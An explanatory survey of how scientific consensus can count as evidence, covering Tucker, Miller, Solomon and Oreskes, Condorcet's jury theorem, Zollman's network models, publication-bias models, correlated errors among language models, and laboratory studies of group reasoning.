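Habermas kept the conditions for discussion, but as a way to check the outcome. We can regard a conclusion as reasonable only if we look at how people reached it and find no obvious exclusion, suppressed arguments or manipulation. Rehg, in *Habermas, Argumentation Theory, and Science Studies*, thinks "process idealizations" is a less misleading name for these conditions than "ideal speech situation". People who consider their discussion rational have to suppose that it comes close enough to meeting the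 conditions. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, reads the later Habermas as a reliabilist, someone who thinks knowledge comes from processes that usually produce true beliefs. On that view, an actual consensus should be judged by whether the process behind it was reliable.

### What else could explain an agreement?

Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement with the first should raise our confidence in a claim only if she would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Her endorsement raises the claim's probability to 75%. If a second expert with the same record judges independently and agrees, the probability rises to 90%. But if the first expert is a guru with a thousand followers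 who believe whatever she says, their agreement leaves the probability at 75%.

Goldman concluded that experts' agreement counts as evidence when they reach their beliefs at least partly independently. Miller objects that scientists who criticize each other and divide up the work are not independent, yet may reach a better conclusion together than any of them would alone. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Goldman counted a person who thinks critically about a claim they hear as partly independent of the speaker. But he said little about how to judge a community in which thousands of people have influenced one another.

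Aviezer Tucker proposed three conditions under which knowledge would be the only good explanation for a community's agreement: nobody has coerced the members, the group is large, and it is "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that the members share no ideology, interest or other property that could explain the agreement instead. He compared this to a controlled experiment. If patients who recover have nothing in common except a drug, the drug probably cured them.

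The philosopher Miriam Solomon thought that a consensus could also come from many different biases that happen to favor the same theory. Tucker answered with a comparison of probabilities. Let C be the consensus, K shared knowledge, and B₁ to Bₙ the biases of n subgroups. He took Solomon's view to require that

P(C|B₁) × P(C|B₂) × … × P(C|Bₙ) > P(C|K).

If subgroups' biases are independent, the chance that every subgroup accepts a claim because of its own bias shrinks quickly as the number of subgroups grows. If each of 20 subgroups has a 0.9 chance of accepting a claim for this reason, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

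Miller gives three replies. First, separate biases often favor the same conclusion, as they did in the long dispute over the cause of stomach ulcers. In his later survey, Miller adds that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality. Second, P(C|K), the probability of consensus when people know the truth, may be low because personal rivalry or misunderstanding can still keep them from agreeing. Third, the product gives the chance that every subgroup accepts the claim, but a consensus does not require every subgroup. In the example, the chance that at least 18 of the 20 subgroups accept the claim is about 68%.

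These replies work best when a field has few separate biases. The example assumes that every bias favors the same claim. If each bias is instead equally likely to favor or oppose a claim, five biases will all favor the same answer on one question in 16. In a field with 100 open questions, that would happen about six times on average. Twenty biases will all favor the same answer on only about one question in 500,000. Tucker's argument is therefore strong if a community contains many unrelated influences. A large community may contain only a few, for example if most of its members trained in the same departments and depend on the same funders.

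### Miller's three conditions

Like Tucker, Miller wants to rule out other explanations of a consensus, such as luck, a shared prejudice or an agreement that experts put on for show. He gives three conditions that together make these unlikely:

- Social calibration: the members agree about the same thing. They accept the same standards of evidence, the same formalism, and the same basic scheme of what exists. The 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo seems to fail here, because delegates reached agreement by leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means still pass as far as its predictions are concerned, since they all use the same mathematics.
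- Apparent consilience of evidence: several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent agreement because scientists have several defensible ways to combine evidence, and these can give different answers.
- Social diversity: the members differ in background, employer, interests and other ways that might affect their judgment. Miller compares this to randomization in a medical trial, which protects against influences that nobody has thought of.

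The more fully a community meets these conditions, the more likely its consensus is to be knowledge-based.

The consensus that HIV causes AIDS does well on all three criteria, which are shared standards, varied evidence and diversity among those who agree. Researchers use shared tests for the virus. Several kinds of evidence support the claim: the virus is present in patients, drugs that block it prolong their lives, and people with hemophilia who caught it from contaminated clotting products died far more often than those who were not infected. Those who accept the claim include publicly funded scientists in many countries, and French and American teams that disputed credit for discovering the virus. Drug companies profit from the claim, but the makers of the clotting products had reason to want it to be false.

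Miller uses an imaginary consensus to show how agreement can fail to support a claim. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Tobacco companies, however, funded all the studies. The different kinds of evidence still seem to point the same way, but the companies' money explains the scientists' agreement at least as well as knowledge does. Miller concludes that this consilience of evidence is not enough without social diversity. He does not conclude that the claim must be false, only that the agreement adds nothing to the evidence, which may be good or bad.

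Jacob Stegenga disagrees about diversity. According to Miller, he holds that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can limit bias, and that too much diversity can make it harder to limit how people interpret the evidence. Better methods would help in the smoking example, but they could not recover an unwelcome study that a company never published, and people outside the industry would have more reason to ask whether such a study existed. Another objection is that science produced many good theories while it excluded most of humanity. Miller answers that those communities still had some diversity, though less, and that some of their theories deserved less confidence than they received. He cites the argument that stereotypes led biologists to overlook the egg's active role in fertilization.

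### The arithmetic of unanimity

Miller supports his objection to Tucker's demand for complete agreement with a short calculation. Suppose each of 100 people has a 0.95 chance of believing a certain truth, and their beliefs are independent. The chance that all 100 believe it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. To find the chance that at least 90 believe it, add up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 dissenters:

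P(at least 90 agree) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 10.

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i dissenters from 100 people. The sum is about 0.99. So a group whose members are each very likely to be right will nearly always reach wide agreement but almost never unanimity. For an even chance of unanimity, each member would need a 99.3% chance of believing the truth, or 99.93% in a community of 1,000.

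Requiring unanimity would rule out most of the agreements worth having. It would also let anyone block a conclusion by finding a single dissenter.

Complete agreement can even be a sign that a community punishes dissent. In an invented example, 5% of communities punish dissent, and 90% of these are unanimous. The other 95% allow dissent and are unanimous only 0.6% of the time, like the group in Miller's calculation. A unanimous community picked at random then has about an 89% chance of being one that punishes dissent. This reasoning does not apply to claims that the evidence has made obvious, such as that water contains oxygen, which chemists all accept without being coerced.

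Miller's calculation shows how often people agree, but not whether they are right. If a shared prejudice gave each of the 100 people a 0.95 chance of believing something false, at least 90 would agree on the falsehood just as often. Like Condorcet's theorem about majority votes, the calculation also assumes that people judge independently, which real experts do only in part.

### What can an outsider check?

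Someone who wants to rely on a consensus first has to know that it exists. The historian Naomi Oreskes searched a database for papers on "global climate change", sorted their abstracts by position, and found none that rejected the view that humans are changing the climate. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid manual sorting by using an algorithm that looks for clusters in the network of citations between papers. The method assumes that a citation usually signals agreement. Critics found different clusters when they separated favorable citations from unfavorable ones, a step that again required someone to judge what the citing authors meant.

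In a 2007 essay, Oreskes asked how we know that the climate consensus is not mistaken. According to Miller, she gave five marks of a good theory: it has inductive support, makes successful predictions, survives attempts to refute it, draws on several kinds of evidence, and explains what we observe. Because the theory of human-caused climate change has all five, she concluded that the consensus on it is knowledge-based.

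Miller points out that this argument does not depend on the consensus itself. If most climate scientists rejected the theory, it would still have the five marks, and by Oreskes's reasoning we should still believe it. Laypeople can use the list only if they can judge whether a theory has these marks, in which case they have little need to ask what experts think. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes put more weight on the community, arguing that scientific claims deserve trust because a diverse group of experts has examined them critically and together.

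In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers advises people to rely on scientific consensus instead of assessing the evidence themselves. He says they should ask whether the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and whether at least 95% of its members would call a claim a fact. He argues that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

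His standard differs from Tucker's in two useful ways. It allows for the few dissenters we should expect from Miller's arithmetic. It also requires that scientists be willing to call the claim a fact, which rules out many claims they accept only as useful assumptions or as a committee's official position.

The historical record behind the standard is harder to assess. Almost nobody surveyed scientists in the past, so historians often have to guess whether an abandoned theory ever met the standard. A defender of the standard could be tempted to decide that a theory did not meet it because the theory turned out to be wrong. The record is also short, since few fields had large international communities before the 20th century. Even if 100 unrelated claims had met the standard and none had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. That rate would still be much lower than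 most laypeople could achieve by judging the evidence themselves. But the standard does not cover the many claims that, for example, 70% of experts accept.

### Solomon's case for dissent

Tucker, Miller, Oreskes and Vickers all think consensus can be good, but Solomon argued in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that we should usually not want it. She used the term "decision vectors" for the reasons and causes that lead scientists to prefer one theory to another. Some of these favor theories with empirical success, such as correct predictions or working technology, but others, such as pride, ideology and a taste for simple theories, do not.

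Solomon thought that a scientific community can do well even if its members keep their biases, as long as the influences that favor empirical success draw scientists to each theory in proportion to its success. If one theory explains six important results and its rival explains four others, these influences should draw about 60% of scientists to the first theory and 40% to the second. If everyone chose the first theory, nobody would follow up the four results that only the rival explains. On this view a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which Solomon thought was rare. She argued from historical cases that scientists often reached consensus for accidental reasons while a rival theory still had successes of its own.

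Solomon also doubted that experts can reach the truth sooner by meeting to agree on it. The US National Institutes of Health ran a Consensus Development Program, in which panels issued joint statements on medical questions. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), she argued that such a statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient, redundant if the evidence is already clear, and helpful only when the evidence is sufficient but people have not yet seen what it shows. By her account, the program's panels usually did not meet at that stage.

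Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend the program. As Miller reports, they distinguish consensus on questions internal to science from consensus on questions that involve both science and policy. A trial may show how much a drug lowers blood pressure but not which patients should take it. A panel can answer the second question and explain its reasons, even if Solomon is right that panels discover little.

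Two other critics thought Solomon had left out how influences work inside a community. Alison Wylie argued that the social factors that spoil discussion would also spoil the distribution of scientists among theories. If a powerful professor can silence objections in a seminar, he can probably also stop his students from working on a rival theory. Longino argued that Solomon's account does not explain how decision vectors affect inquiry, so we cannot use it to decide whom to trust in a scientific debate.

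Solomon's argument is strongest as advice about what to work on, rather than what to believe. A chemist may spend years on an idea she thinks has a 10% chance of being right, because the discovery would be important. Similarly, nearly all the experts in a field could agree that a theory is probably true while some of them kept developing its rivals. This would preserve much of what Solomon valued in dissent and still give outsiders a consensus to consult. But it may be unstable, because young scientists may be reluctant to build a career on a theory their colleagues think is wrong.

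Longino accepts that rational disagreement may be permanent when scientists start from incompatible background assumptions, while Philip Kitcher denies that this is possible. If Longino is right, a lack of consensus does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. An outsider then has to decide how to treat the people who disagree.

Miller suggests that his approach and Tucker's can deal with manufactured doubt. If money best explains why a few people dissent, and knowledge best explains why everyone else agrees, we can still rely on the majority. This requires a judgment about the dissenters' motives. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner instead gave four conditions that together mark dissent as harmful:

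1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. The research shields producers from risk at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Suppose a company pays for a study that finds its pesticide safe, in a dispute where a mistake could poison farmworkers. If the study follows the usual standards of the field, it does not meet the second condition, so this test gives no grounds for calling the study harmful, whoever paid for it. If the researchers tested too few animals to detect a known danger, other scientists can show this from the published methods.

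## Mathematical models of communities of inquirers

Tucker, Miller and Solomon disagreed partly about quantities, such as how likely a group's members are to agree because of their biases. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate such quantities for an imaginary community whose rules they have chosen. The earliest models describe people voting on a question, and later ones describe scientists collecting and sharing evidence.

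### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, when one of the answers is correct. He assumed that each member has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than 0.5, and that the members' errors are independent. If the group has an odd number of members n, the probability that its majority is right is

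P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Condorcet's theorem applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If the members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If members do worse than chance, larger groups are less reliable. When each of 101 people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

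Larger groups can also do worse if the new members are less competent than the old ones. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

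The independence assumption is even harder to satisfy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone relies on one misleading source, such as a faulty instrument, and gets the wrong answer. Otherwise, each member is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others.

| Group size | Independent errors | 20% chance that one source misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
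| 101 | 98% | 78% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Each number in the last column is 0.8 times the number beside it, so accuracy cannot exceed 80% however large the group. The comparison is a little unfair, since the individuals in the last column are less accurate to begin with. If we raise their accuracy to 75% when the source does not mislead them, they are right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of 11 is right 77% of the time, slightly more often than with independent errors. But a majority of 101 still cannot exceed 80%, so the shared source lowers accuracy most in large groups.

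A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but their errors can still be correlated because they may share evidence, concepts and methods, or even a noisy room. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for such common causes. It assumes that shared circumstances are at least as likely to favor the truth by any given amount as to favor the wrong answer by that amount. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer, so adding voters cannot overcome misleading circumstances.

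Votes that share common causes are usually only partly correlated. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, a group of N people has an effective size of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) takes from earlier work on juries. With a correlation of 0.1, chance affects the vote share of 100 people about as much as that of nine independent people, and the effective size stays below ten however large the group is.

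People also make their errors less independent by copying each other. In one classic model, each member copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability. Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time when judging alone, but followers copy the leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, each follower has only a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of being right. A very large group is therefore almost always wrong when its leader is, and does no better than the leader alone.

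Even perfectly rational people can settle on the wrong answer together. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a line of people who each privately draw three marbles from a bag, then announce whether they think it contains more red or more blue ones. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people say "red." The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out or outweighs her own evidence, and the next announcement adds a little more. She therefore says "red" too, and the people behind her reason the same way. A long row of identical announcements may then reflect only the first few draws. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can lead even an infinitely large group to the wrong answer unless someone occasionally gets evidence strong enough to outweigh everything they have heard.

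### The Zollman effect

In these models the evidence simply arrives. Scientists have to choose what to investigate, and they may learn nothing more about a theory once everybody stops working on it. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this situation in 1998, which Zollman later applied to science. It works as follows:

1. There are two methods, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows how often the old one works. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which.
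2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
3. In each round, she uses the method that she thinks is better and records her results.
4. She also sees the results of the colleagues she is in contact with.
5. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule. This means that she multiplies the odds that the new method is better by the probability of the results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse.
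6. The rounds continue until everyone uses the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

A group that returns to the old method can never recover, because using the old method reveals nothing about the new one.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives an example with four researchers who all see one another's results. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it, C and D, both have bad luck. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

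| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, at the start | Treatment used | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Each bad result multiplies everyone's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, and fall to 0.86 after two bad results, a belief of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, and they never learn that the new one was better. Both results would be bad 16% of the time. If D had not seen C's result, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have tested the new treatment again, and a good result might have brought the others back.

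To find out whether this happens often, Zollman simulated three kinds of network. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to all the others. In a complete network, every scientist sees everyone's results. He ran each simulation 10,000 times, and the new method was always better than the old. At every network size he tried, the cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often. With ten scientists, the complete network succeeded about 89% of the time and the cycle about 97%. Philosophers call this advantage of sparse networks the Zollman effect.

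The wheel does worse than the cycle. To test whether the influential person at the wheel's center is the reason, Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six people. In the six-person networks, inequality in the number of links had no correlation with success. The best predictor was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks did worse. A run of bad results changes many minds at once in a dense network, but in a sparse one it affects only a few people while others continue testing the new method.

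Evidence for the better method also spreads slowly in a sparse network. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that a complete network of 100 scientists settled on the better method 99.1% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. A cycle of the same size always succeeded but needed 1,977 rounds. If each round were a one-month trial, the complete network would take less than two years and the cycle about 165.

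Sparse networks also lose their advantage in reliability when the new method is worse than the old one. Scientists who use a bad new method discover its faults, so it is eventually abandoned in every network, and sooner in denser ones. If only one new method in ten is an improvement, a sparse network is more reliable than a dense one in one project out of ten but slower in all of them.

### Other ways to keep a theory alive

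Zollman believed that the three networks ranked in the same order however much the methods differed. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. A scientist using the new method could expect 501 successes, but chance typically moves the count by about 16, so the new method would have fewer than 500 successes, and look worse than the old one, about 46% of the time. If the new method worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

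The Zollman effect fades as the methods become easier to tell apart. With ten scientists, the gap between the cycle and the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%. The gap also shrank when the group was larger or each scientist ran more trials per round. It never reversed in this version of the model, but over most of the range the only visible difference was that sparse networks were slower.

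The sparse network thus helps only when good data are scarce, yet it keeps scientists from seeing some of those data. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists could instead keep investigating both theories, or require more evidence before they abandon one. Either policy lets everyone use all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the method that looks worse. Cycles performed better when scientists did this 5% of the time, but complete networks performed better when they did it 35% of the time. These differences also shrank as the problem became easier.

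Transient diversity helps in all these cases. Scientists pursue competing theories long enough for evidence to distinguish between them, and then the community converges. Zollman developed the idea in a 2010 paper that uses the history of ulcer research as its main example. He found that a group can preserve diversity either by limiting communication or by starting with strong opinions, which take more evidence to change. When a group did both, its scientists kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other aids to group problem solving work in the same way, including individual habit and errors in communication.

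These models make Kuhn's defense of commitment more precise. A few stubborn scientists can keep a good theory from being abandoned after unlucky early results, but the community benefits only if they eventually yield to the evidence. The models support Solomon's claim that early consensus can be harmful, but they do not support endless dissent.

Every way of preserving diversity has drawbacks. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five influences on hard choices between theories: the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of initial beliefs, the way scientists learn, and weak ties between separate groups. They concluded that reducing contact is only one way to avoid settling on a bad theory too early, and that more accuracy often requires far more resources. A funder would therefore want to know both how often each remedy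 leads to the truth and how many extra experiments it needs.

Scientists can share both data and opinions about theories, and it matters which they share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the 18th-century dispute over combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, burning things release a substance and so should lose mass, whereas according to the oxygen theory, they combine with part of the air and can gain mass. The model's "pluralist" agents have separate beliefs about what each theory predicts and how likely each is to be true. "Monist" agents have only one set of estimates, so they can correct a prediction but cannot recognize that a rival theory explains the data better.

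In one simulation, four pluralist agents saw strong evidence for the oxygen theory and twenty saw only weak evidence. The twenty came to accept the theory when agents shared how strongly they favored each theory. When agents shared only what they believed within each theory, the twenty made slightly better predictions but adopted the oxygen theory more slowly than if nobody had communicated.

More communication did harm in the example of the four medical researchers, but there C and D had misleading results to share, while the four informed agents in the combustion model had good evidence. Had their evidence been bad, the same messages would presumably have spread an error. Hallgren and colleagues say that their work does not establish that pluralism improves discovery. Their agents never have to choose which experiments to run, and neither theory can disappear for lack of interest, which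 is the danger in Zollman's model.

### Biased scientists and missing results

In the models above, scientists accept whatever honest colleagues report. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) adds confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. In its model, a scientist accepts a colleague's result with probability λᵗ, where λ is how likely the result seemed to her beforehand and t measures her intolerance. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If a result seemed 10% likely, she has a 32% chance of accepting it when t is 0.5 and a 1% chance when t is 2.

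Moderate bias often helped the group. Scientists who discounted some of the evidence against a method kept testing it, so the group was less likely to abandon a good method too soon. A stronger bias, which made them entirely ignore theories they did not favor, could divide the community permanently. Moderate bias therefore has the same effect as strong initial opinions. The result also fits Popper's view that one scientist's prejudice does little harm if others can challenge it, although in this model contrary evidence must still have some chance of influencing the prejudiced scientist.

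A company that wants a particular answer poses a different problem, because no evidence will change its position. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modeled agents who try only to sway the community toward their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that well-connected networks did better when such agents were present, the opposite of Zollman's result. In a later model, Holman and Bruner showed that industry can mislead a field without corrupting anyone. If a company funds honest scientists whose methods happen to favor its product, those scientists publish more and attract more students, so their methods spread.

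James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Bruner modeled a propagandist who shares only the genuine results that suit him. Policymakers who hear from him can come to believe something false even while the scientists reach the truth. With a fixed budget, he does better to fund many small studies than a few large ones, since small studies are more often wrong by chance. For example, if each of 20 small studies has a 30% chance of wrongly finding a harmful product safe, he can expect to have six such reports to show to a legislature, none of them fraudulent.

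Journals can unintentionally help establish false claims by publishing positive results more readily than negative ones. In *Publication Bias and the Canonization of False Facts* (2016), Silas Nissen and colleagues modeled this bias in a community that tests one claim repeatedly and accepts it as fact once the published evidence seems strong enough. Readers in the model update by Bayes' rule as if every result had been published. The researchers found that false claims often become accepted facts unless journals publish enough of the negative results.

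Suppose 100 teams test a false claim in a field where 5% of tests of false claims and 80% of tests of true claims come out positive. Five of the teams get a positive result, and journals publish all five. Each positive result multiplies a reader's odds that the claim is true by 16 (0.80/0.05), and each negative result divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20).

If journals publish one in 20 negative results, readers see about five positive and five negative results, and the odds they give the false claim rise more than 400-fold. If journals publish one in five, readers see 19 negative results alongside the five positive ones, and those odds fall by a factor of about seven million. Belief in the false claim tends to grow if journals publish less than about 9% of negative results. This threshold rises to about 44% if careless methods raise the true false-positive rate to 20% while readers still assume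 it is 5%.

The readers in this example reason correctly from the results they can see. Adding more readers would not help, because they would all lack the same results. They could correct for the bias if they knew how many studies were missing.

Scientists can also misjudge theories when nobody hides anything. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which scientists collect data, build theories and copy parts of each other's theories. A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data scientists have gathered, and its actual success is how well it fits the simulated world. The simulated scientists consistently overestimated their theories. Communities that preferred to copy successful-looking theories discarded poor ones efficiently but explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. When scientists chose whom to learn from so as to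 maximize perceived success, actual success fell.

### Populations of language models

Researchers now also simulate communities of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Many older simulations of opinion assume that people repeatedly average their views with their neighbors'. Under this assumption, nobody can end up outside the range of opinions they have heard, and the pattern of links between people determines how fast the group agrees. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way.

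He gave each of eight models a history in which it had already given its confidence in a claim, such as 20%. He then showed it a peer's figure, such as 80%, and measured its new confidence. The 45 claims included true statements, uncertain ones and popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. When the two figures were far apart, the models moved away from the peer's opinion in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, which averaging cannot produce.

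Dhayalkar then placed 12 live agents at a time in different networks. Changing the network moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by as much as 0.82. He also simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using a rule fitted to each model's earlier answers because running the models themselves would have cost too much. In these simulations, the density of links explained almost none of the outcome.

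For four of the eight models, most simulated populations came to believe the false claims, as small shifts toward agreement added up over many exchanges. Another model rejected the false claims only because it tended to lower its confidence in everything, and its live groups came to doubt a true claim as well. Their consensus against the false claims was correct but not knowledge-based.

These results do not refute Zollman's, because Dhayalkar's agents exchange levels of confidence and never collect evidence. In Zollman's model, links matter because they determine who learns of which experiment. Without experiments, a tendency shared by all the agents can easily decide the outcome. The eight models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters, and Dhayalkar cautions that much larger ones may behave differently.

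Larger models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions, and the majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

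Part of the majority's shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting better ones, as in the example of the expert with two less competent colleagues. But 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors probably matter a great deal. Panels of models that judge other models' work also share errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found them 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent.

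If nominally separate agents share their errors, the number who agree is weak evidence that they are right. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times and taking its most common answer removes random slips but not consistent mistakes. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Further answers then add little evidence, as with Goldman's guru, whose followers believe whatever she believes.

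*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* recommends that AI reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that each record an assessment before seeing the others'. Recording assessments independently would prevent copying and cascades, but it cannot remove errors the reviewers started with. Using different model families should help with those errors, but how much is uncertain because errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, which people would most like to use as reviewers.

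### Applying the models to real fields

Applying Zollman's model to a real field requires knowing how much better the new theory is than the old one, which is what the scientists are trying to find out. The model also assumes that the scientists know the old method's success rate and that the new method has one of only a few possible rates. Zollman thought some real choices come close to this. Bala and Goyal's example was African farmers deciding whether to replace a familiar crop with a new seed. The model is a less natural description of physicists who do not yet know what the rival theories will be.

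The models' advice also depends on which danger they include. Sparse networks protect honest scientists from early bad luck, but dense ones do better against agents who always push the same view. A medical field may well have both small trials and industry funding, and neither model shows which problem is worse there. In his survey of the research, Zollman concludes that there is no general answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. Rosenstock and colleagues treat such models as accounts of what could happen in a real community. They think a result deserves more attention if it survives many changes in the assumptions, and that the need for transient diversity survives such changes while the benefit of fewer links does not.

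Most of these simulated communities also lack the kind of criticism that Longino thought most important. The agents exchange results or opinions, but none of them points out that an experiment rests on a bad assumption. If every agent interprets the data using the same mistaken assumption, more rounds and more links between agents will only make the community surer of the wrong answer.

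## Laboratory experiments on group reasoning

Real people, unlike most of the simulated scientists, can criticize each other's reasoning. Psychologists have tested how much such criticism helps by giving groups problems with known answers.

### The four-card puzzle

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these problems in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

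The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people pick E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, which allows consonants to go with even numbers. People who pick the 4 are looking for a card that fits the rule instead of one that could refute it.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, to 143 college students. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six that discussed it. Many groups probably worked out the answer by criticizing each other's suggestions, although discussion may also have kept people at the puzzle for longer. Voting could not have produced this result, because a majority of five people who are each right 9% of the time is right less than 1% of the time. Adopting the answer of a member who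 already knew it could not have produced it either, because only about 40% of the groups would have had such a member.

People can learn from each other in this way without a common goal. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced the discussion with auctions in which participants competed for money. The participants learned to solve the card puzzle about as well as people in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed this to pooled information and feedback from gains and losses.

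### Argument or confidence?

A group may adopt a correct answer because a member explains it well or only because she sounds confident. Open criticism helps a group find the truth reliably only if explanations matter more than confidence. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the two influences in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014).

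Forty-two students in Paris first answered three misleading arithmetic problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no indication of how confident that person had been. Students who had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

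Another experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people think there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one such argument, and the most confident were as likely to change as the least confident. The researchers then altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of 26 people with the right answer abandoned it, which suggests that readers were following the logic and not just the wording.

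The researchers also asked Swiss students to solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The success rate rose from 22% alone to 63% in groups. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 settled on the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups solved it even though none of their members had done so alone.

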